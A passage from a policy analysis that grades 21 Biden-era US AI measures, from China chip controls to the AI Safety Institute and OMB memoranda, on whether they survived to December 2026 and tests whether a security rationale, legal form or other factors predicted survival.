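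The Justice Department has a task force with a similar name, but it does not examine models before release. Bracewell's *The Implications Of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) describes plans for the task force to coordinate prosecutions and civil cases over the misuse of AI, and to act as the department's contact point for Clayton's group.

### Compared with the reports Biden ordered

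In section 4.2 of Order 14110, Biden asked companies to send in reports. He did not ask officials to review models, although PPC Land described Order 14409 as the revival of a safety review that Trump had abolished.

| | Order 14110, section 4.2 (2023) | Order 14409, section 3 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | More than 10²⁶ training operations, or ownership of a very large computing cluster | Level of cyber ability, set by classified tests |
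| Dangers covered | Biological weapons, cyberattacks, influence on events, models that copy themselves | Cyberattacks |
| Information given | Training plans, protection of weights, results of the company's own tests | Access to the model, for up to 30 days |
| Timing | From the planning of a training run | Before release to trusted partners |
| Agency | Commerce | NSA designates models; Treasury, NSA and CISA design the framework |
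| Compulsion | Compulsory, under the Defense Production Act | Voluntary |
| Power to stop a release | None | None, but the government helps choose the first users |
| Publicity | Threshold and topics public, answers confidential | Threshold, rules and results all unpublished |

Under Biden's order, a developer that had not tested for a danger would have had nothing to report about it, whereas the NSA can run its own tests on the model. In this respect, the review is closer to the AI Safety Institute's 2024 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic than to the reporting requirement.

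The reports would have given officials other information earlier, including which companies were planning large training runs. In 2026 the government could still ask about such things, and the Congressional Research Service expects companies that join the review to be asked about training data and their own red-team results. But the companies do not have to answer, and section 3 does not apply to cluster owners.

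The reporting requirement therefore did not return, and its grade remains "rescinded" without "remade". If developers cannot really refuse a review, one could argue for "remade", since the same few companies now show the government their models under pressure. Even then, they provide something different, at a later stage and for fewer dangers. The argument would be much stronger if the White House published the framework and it asked for training plans and security measures.

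Two other abandoned measures did return: DNA screening, in the November policy, and some of the companies' 2023 promises, in the September accord.

The control on model weights did not return in 2026. Lutnick's letter came closest, because it also required a licence before foreigners could have an advanced American model. But it applied to one company's models for less than three weeks, and BIS removed the weights control from its regulations in November. No published rule on weights now covers a developer that wants to store a copy of its best closed model abroad, though Commerce could still require a licence by letter.

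## Did a security rationale predict survival?

A security rationale did not predict survival. Of the 12 measures that Biden officials defended mainly on security grounds, three were still operating in December 2026, compared with six of the other nine. The three surviving security measures were all binding rules aimed at China.

If officials defended a measure in more than one way, the table shows the alternative code in brackets. "Provisional" marks a grade based on incomplete evidence.

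| | Measure | Code | December 2025 | December 2026 | Legal form | Who bore the cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Chip and equipment controls on China | Security | Kept | Altered | Interim final rules | Chip and tool makers |
| 2 | AI Diffusion Rule | Security | Lapsed | Rescinded | Interim final rule | Chip makers, cloud companies, partner countries |
| 3 | Control on model weights | Security | Lapsed | Rescinded | Interim final rule | Frontier developers |
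| 4 | Foundry due diligence rule | Security | Kept (provisional) | Altered | Interim final rule | Chip manufacturers, mostly foreign |
| 5 | Outbound investment rule | Security | Kept | Kept | Final rule | American investors |
| 6 | Identification of foreign cloud customers | Security | Lapsed | Lapsed | Proposed rule | American cloud companies |
| 7 | Defense Production Act reporting | Security (safety) | Rescinded | Rescinded | Executive order, proposed rule | Frontier developers |
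| 8 | NSM-25 | Security (rights) | Kept | Rescinded | National security memorandum | Defence and intelligence agencies |
| 9 | Gene synthesis screening | Security | Lapsed | Rescinded, remade | Condition on research funding | DNA suppliers, laboratories |
| 10 | Data centre order | Security (industrial) | Rescinded | Rescinded | Executive order | Companies leasing federal land |
| 11 | AI Safety Institute | Safety (security) | Altered | Altered | Office, voluntary agreements | NIST, companies that volunteer |
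| 12 | AI Risk Management Framework and profile | Safety (rights) | Kept | Kept (provisional) | Voluntary guidance | Companies that use it |
| 13 | AI 800-1 | Security (safety) | Lapsed (provisional) | Lapsed (provisional) | Draft guidance | Nobody yet |
| 14 | Company safety commitments | Safety (security) | Lapsed | Lapsed, remade | Voluntary agreement | Companies that signed |
| 15 | AI Safety and Security Board | Security (safety) | Rescinded | Rescinded | Advisory committee | Homeland Security |
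| 16 | M-24-10, on agencies' use of AI | Rights (safety) | Altered | Altered | OMB memorandum | Federal agencies |
| 17 | M-24-18, on agencies' purchases of AI | Rights (safety) | Altered | Altered | OMB memorandum | Agencies and their suppliers |
| 18 | Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights | Rights | Lapsed | Lapsed | Statement of principles | Nobody directly |
| 19 | Guidance on hiring, work, housing and credit | Rights | Rescinded | Rescinded | Agency guidance | Employers, landlords, lenders |
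| 20 | Ban on discrimination through clinical tools | Rights | Kept | Kept (provisional) | Final rule | Hospitals, insurers, doctors |
| 21 | Transparency in health record software | Rights (safety) | Kept | Kept (provisional) | Final rule | Health software developers |

### Counting survivors by rationale

Counting "kept" and "altered" as survival, security did worst of the three rationales under the main codes.

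| | Main codes, 2025 | Main codes, 2026 | Alternative codes, 2025 | Alternative codes, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security | 4 of 12 | 3 of 12 | 4 of 9 | 4 of 9 |
| Safety | 2 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 3 of 6 | 3 of 6 |
| Rights | 4 of 6 | 4 of 6 | 3 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| All | 10 of 21 | 9 of 21 | 10 of 20 | 9 of 20 |

The alternative codes almost close the gap in survival between security measures and the others. Under them, four of nine security measures survive to December 2026, compared with five of the other 11. The data centre order is excluded because its alternative code is industrial policy. Five measures leave the security group, and none of them survived. The AI Safety Institute, which survived, and the company commitments join it.

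A supporter of the security explanation could choose the code for each measure that most favors that explanation. Even then, security measures have only a small lead in December 2026, with four of eight surviving compared with five of 12 others. Changing one grade would be enough to erase that lead.

The result depends more on the survival grades than on the rationale codes. Six of the December 2026 grades could reasonably change. NSM-25, gene synthesis screening and AI 800-1 could become survivals, and the AI Safety Institute and the two health rules could become losses. If all six changed, security measures would have the higher survival rate under the main codes, at six of 12 against three of nine for the others. At least five of the six would have to change for security measures to lead.

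### What 21 measures can show

Suppose the rationale made no difference, and the nine survivals fell at random among the 21 measures. The probability that exactly k of them would be security measures is

C(12, k) × C(9, 9 − k) ÷ C(21, 9)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. Adding the results for k = 0 to 3 gives 20,965 ÷ 293,930, or about 7%. Chance alone would therefore produce a result this poor for security about one time in 14. Under the alternative codes, chance would give security 9 × 9 ÷ 20 = 4.05 survivors on average, and it has four.

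This calculation treats the measures as independent, which they aren't. BIS dropped the Diffusion Rule and the control on model weights in one decision, and OMB replaced its two memoranda together. The list also consists of prominent measures rather than a random sample, and a list of routine ones might look quite different. The percentages are therefore weak evidence about whether a future measure would survive under a future president.

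Even this small sample shows that a security rationale was not enough to protect a measure, since nine of the 12 failed despite having one. The table does not show that the rationale made failure more likely, which would be much harder to establish.

### Legal form

A measure's legal form predicts its survival better than its rationale does, and classifying measures by form requires no judgement about officials' motives. All three binding rules that went through public comment before taking effect were graded "kept" in both December 2025 and December 2026, though two of the 2026 grades are provisional. Two of BIS's four interim final rules survived, both with changes. Of the 14 weaker instruments, five survived to December 2025 and four to December 2026. The three unfinished drafts, on cloud customers, developers' reports and misuse of models, all failed.

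A security rationale did not predict survival even among measures of similar legal force. Among the binding rules, three of the five security measures survived, as did both rights measures. Among the weaker instruments, none of the seven security measures survived to December 2026, while four of the seven others did.

In *To Revoke or Not Revoke*, Thrower (2017) sought to explain why some executive orders last even though later administrations can easily change them. Thrower later urged scholars, in *Executive Order Formation and the Duration of Policy*, to study how the way an order is made affects how long it lasts. The record of the three commented rules suggests the same question is worth asking about regulations.

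The four weaker instruments that survived need another explanation. *Persistent Unilateral Action* argues that a president acting alone can shift policy durably if the action starts to soften the opposition, so success depends on the power of interest groups. The AI Safety Institute fits this argument well. In March 2025 OpenAI asked the White House to turn the institute into a "single, efficient 'front door'" to the government, according to *Renaming the US AI Safety Institute Is About Priorities, Not Semantics* (Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka, 2025). Three months later Lutnick made it industry's main point of contact.

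Legal form does not fully explain which measures survived. BIS ended the Diffusion Rule's practical effect with an announcement, although the text remained formally binding. Two years is also a short test of rules that take a year or more to repeal. The health department proposed repealing the transparency rule in December 2025, so legal form may only delay repeal. Officials also choose the form, and they probably put the effort of a full rulemaking into measures that already have support.

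*An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026) records legal force separately from content when comparing countries' policies, because a recommendation and an enforceable duty can describe the same conduct. For example, the Blueprint recommended notifying people affected by AI, and M-24-10 required it. OMB still cut the notice requirement, so legal force preserved the instrument but not that duty.

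### Pairs that separate the explanations

Comparing two similar measures with different outcomes can rule out whatever they had in common. The grades in the table are for December 2026.

| Survived | Did not survive | What they shared | Explanations the pair weakens | What it cannot separate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foundry rule (altered) | AI Diffusion Rule (rescinded) | Agency, legal form, security reason, week of issue | Rationale, legal form, late timing | Cost to American firms, effect on partners, focus on China |
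| M-24-10 (altered) | NSM-25 and its framework (rescinded) | Duties on agencies, including checks for bias | Security rationale | Statutes, the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic |
| Outbound investment rule (kept) | Cloud customer proposal (lapsed) | Security reason, emergency powers, foreign threat, duties on American firms | Foreign target | Completion, link to Order 14110, support in Congress |
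| Clinical tools rule (kept) | Guidance on hiring, housing and credit (rescinded) | Concern with discrimination | Rationale, partisan meaning | Legal form, agency in charge |
| AI Safety Institute (altered) | AI Safety and Security Board (rescinded) | Weak legal form, "safety" in the name | Security rationale, hostility to the word | Industry support, the general cut in committees |
| Chip controls on China (altered) | Defense Production Act reporting (rescinded) | Agency, security reason | Cost to companies | Legal form, target, age, link to Order 14110 |

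The foundry and Diffusion rules offer the clearest comparison. BIS issued them a day apart, and in November 2026 it tightened the foundry rule and rescinded the Diffusion Rule in the same document. BIS had objected in 2025 to the Diffusion Rule's rationing of chips among friendly countries, whereas the foundry rule mainly inconvenienced Chinese chip designers and the foreign manufacturers who served them. However, the foundry rule may not have operated in 2025, so BIS may have had little reason to remove it.

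Comparing M-24-10 with its national security counterpart, the framework under NSM-25, comes closest to a direct test of whether a security rationale helped measures survive. OMB rewrote the civilian memorandum and kept most of its duties. Trump ended the framework, and its replacement does not appear to be public. But the result depends on the date, because in December 2025 the framework was still intact, while OMB had already cut the civilian memorandum's rights text. For the 14 months between OMB's rewrite and NSPM-11, the security label, or simple neglect, protected the framework.

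The chip controls and the reporting requirement differ in too many ways for a comparison to show why only the chip controls lasted. But the government did not simply drop the measure that cost companies more. The reporting requirement would have meant a little paperwork, while the chip controls blocked sales to China that earned Nvidia billions of dollars in one quarter once the government allowed them.

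### Foreign targets, cost, timing, age and Congress

Within the security group, three of the six measures with a foreign target survived to December 2026, and none of the six domestic ones did. This is weak evidence that a foreign target helped, because five of the six foreign measures were binding rules and none of the domestic ones were. The only non-binding foreign measure, the cloud proposal, lapsed.

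A narrower rule fits all twelve security measures. The three binding rules aimed specifically at China survived, and the other nine measures failed. A rule chosen after the outcomes are known can easily be made to fit, but this one has some independent support. *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence* (Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells, 2025) analyses 25 statements by government bodies, technical organisations and news outlets. It distinguishes threat-based security language, which names an adversary and justifies exceptional action, from risk-based language, which promotes prevention through ordinary regulation. It classifies Order 14110 as mainly risk-based, with "risk" accounting for 42% of its coding and "regulation" for 20%.

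"Security" may be too broad a category to predict survival. The three security measures that survived named an adversary, while gene synthesis screening and the infrastructure board mostly addressed dangers regardless of who might cause them. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells, however, think risk management leads to more sustainable policy. The OMB memoranda and the health rules partly support this view, since both survived as ordinary administrative routines that did not involve an adversary.

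Cost to companies is a poor predictor of which measures survived. Four measures (NSM-25, the institute, the infrastructure board and M-24-10) mainly imposed duties on the government itself, but only two of them survived. Cost better explains changes to individual measures. BIS cited the burden on American companies as a reason for dropping the Diffusion Rule, and Nvidia lobbied before the government eased the terms for H200 sales.

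Four measures date from Biden's last month, and only one of them, the foundry rule, survived, compared with eight of the other 17. Being issued so late probably hurt the measures' chances, since nobody had yet organised a business around the Diffusion Rule or the data centre order. But timing can't be the deciding factor, because the foundry rule survived and the Diffusion Rule, issued the same week, did not.

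Age alone does not explain which measures survived, because the China controls and the Blueprint both date from October 2022. Origins in Trump's first term look like a better explanation. Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman (2025), in *From Turing to Tomorrow*, note that his administration tightened restrictions on Chinese technology companies, notably Huawei, between 2018 and 2020. Siddiqui and colleagues write that semiconductor controls began under Trump in 2020 and that Biden's Commerce Department expanded them four times. M-24-10 also had a precursor under Trump, a 2020 order on agencies' use of AI. Friedler and Selbst (2025), in *5 points of bipartisan agreement on how to regulate AI*, trace the idea of limits on the government's own AI through all three administrations.

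Six months before the election, FPRI (2024), a foreign policy think tank, anticipated much of this. It found "substantial and surprising overlap" between Trump's and Biden's AI policies, including on export controls, but a real difference over how far executive action should go. The cloud proposal is harder to explain because it came from an order Trump himself had signed, though it was still a draft.

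Support in Congress is hard to test as a cause of survival, because it can also follow survival. Lawmakers wrote the outbound investment programme into statute in December 2025, after Trump had left Biden's rule in place for 11 months. In January 2026 they approved up to $10 million for CAISI and $55 million for NIST's AI research and measurement, according to *Trump's AI policy team came into office opposing everything Biden did* (Goldman, 2026). By then Lutnick had decided to keep CAISI. M-24-10 is better evidence of the effect of support in Congress, because the statutes behind it predate Trump's return. Gene synthesis screening had supporters in both parties but still lapsed for 18 months.

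The last rival explanation is that partisan associations determined which measures survived. The 2024 Republican platform accused Biden of using Order 14110 to impose "Radical Leftwing ideas" on AI, and only two of the eight measures that came entirely from that order survived to December 2026, compared with seven of the other 13. But all eight were weak instruments, and weak instruments that did not come entirely from the order did little better, with two of six surviving. Once legal form is taken into account, little of the association between Order 14110 and survival remains.

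### Whether the rationale kept a measure in force

In January 2025, *The National Security Memo on AI* (Shaw, 2025), published by the Institute for Law & AI, predicted how NSM-25 would fare. Shaw expected Trump to remove the provisions on bias first, and to keep those on countering foreign spying and recruiting specialists. Shaw thought the testing provisions might also survive, because they focused on national security and put no duties on companies, but warned that Trump might find it more convenient to repeal the whole document than to remove individual provisions.

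Most of these predictions were right about which provisions would survive but, apart from that warning, wrong about whether the memorandum itself would. NSPM-11, Trump's replacement for NSM-25, dropped the bias checks and kept the counterintelligence help and the special hiring provisions. It contains no instruction to test developers' models for dangers to the public, but CAISI continued that testing under its own mandate. Career officials may have helped NSM-25 last as long as it did. The Washington Times (2024) reported that John Beieler, the intelligence agencies' AI chief, wanted approaches that would hold up under the next administration.

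The law firm Steptoe made a broader claim in *The Trump Administration's AI Agenda*. It acknowledged that the administration disliked the concept of "AI safety", which the administration associated with censorship and political bias, but warned against expecting a retreat everywhere. It said early signs pointed to stronger national security laws on AI. This forecast was fair for controls on China, which the administration both tightened and loosened, but poor for the other nine security measures.

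*US AI Action Plan Prioritizes Innovation*, from the transatlantic relations think tank CEPA, took the opposite view, that Trump had dismantled Biden's policy, including his "high-fence approach" to advanced AI. That fits the Diffusion Rule but not the chip controls, which BIS kept. A reader of only one of these two analyses would have misjudged about half the export control measures.

### Whether it kept the content

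Surviving measures often changed in ways the grades don't show. The outbound investment rule is the only security measure whose content did not change. BIS cited national security when it loosened the chip controls, the same reason it had earlier given for refusing H200 sales.

*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) warned that when policymakers equate national security with AI leadership, they create "a nearly irresistible argument against meaningful regulation". Trump's data centre order supports this warning, because it kept national security as a reason for building data centres but dropped Biden's security conditions. The end of the reporting requirement fits less well, because Trump's officials gave no security reason for it.

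In mixed measures, the parts with a security rationale tended to last, though one of the three cases was a clear exception. At the AI Safety Institute, Lutnick kept the tests for cyber, biological and chemical threats and removed bias from the list of risks. NSPM-11 followed a similar pattern, but the data centre order followed the opposite one.

Analysts disagreed about whether the institute's new name signalled a real change. Carvão and colleagues argue that it marked a turn from long-term risk and public accountability towards speed and competitiveness. In their analysis of 10,068 public comments on the AI Action Plan, about 94% of civil society responses stressed the public interest and responsible AI, while 41% of those from large technology companies favoured faster development with fewer restraints. Whitford (2025) nevertheless found "a certain continuity" with Biden in the finished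 plan, particularly on studying and testing advanced models.

CAISI told the press in May 2026 that it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, so it was doing actual testing. But its mission no longer covered loss of control in American models, so it could miss a model that fails without an attacker. The Center for AI Policy's *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* warned of a "potentially dangerous narrowing of focus" when Britain renamed its own institute.

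The two OMB memoranda also survived without much of their protection for rights. Friedler and Selbst find that the Biden and Trump versions agree on five points and differ substantively on two, equity protections and notice to individuals. Their list of agreements slightly overstates the continuity because it includes public consultation, which Trump's OMB reduced to optional feedback.

### Whether it made a return easier

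Of the 12 measures that had failed by December 2026, the government remade two, gene synthesis screening and the company commitments. The first is a security measure, and the second is coded mainly as safety, with security as the alternative. The government remade neither of the two failed rights measures, but two cases are too few to support a conclusion.

The wider shift in 2026 is better evidence. Goldman reported in May that an administration elected on opposition to Biden's AI oversight was preparing broadly similar policies, framed more around national security risks than ethics or existential danger. Kevin Hassett, who directs the National Economic Council, said that models should be "proven safe — just like an FDA drug" before release. That is a safety argument, although Hassett had begun with software vulnerabilities. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, called the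 change a "180".

The Week's *AI* gives three causes for the return of testing: Mythos alarmed national security officials, other countries began writing their own rules, and David Sacks lost his post as AI adviser in March. Only the first is about security, and Sacks's departure would have made a return easier under any rationale. The Congressional Research Service found that some tasks in Order 14409 resemble those in Order 14110, and that the new order continues a long federal preference for voluntary evaluations. A security rationale may have made testing acceptable again, but only on a voluntary basis.

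Observers also disagree about how far the return went. Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, read the two June directives as a sign of a "more cautious, custodial stance". By October, the White House had apparently gone in the other direction by endorsing self-policing, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026).

A security rationale was not enough on its own to bring a measure back. Reporting under the Defense Production Act did not return, although BIS had the draft questions and, for most of the period, the legal power to require the reports. The cloud proposal did not return either, although it would have closed a gap that former officials were complaining about in November 2026. DNA screening did return, and the companies that would have to do it were asking for it.

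The Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, opened an investigation of several leading AI companies after the summer's security breaches, according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026). The law firm expects the commission to compel executives to testify and hand over documents. The commission's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, is relying on existing law and has warned against letting companies use safety concerns to win rules that keep out competitors. The investigation did not revive any Biden measure, but it is compulsory, unlike the White House accord and the review of frontier models.
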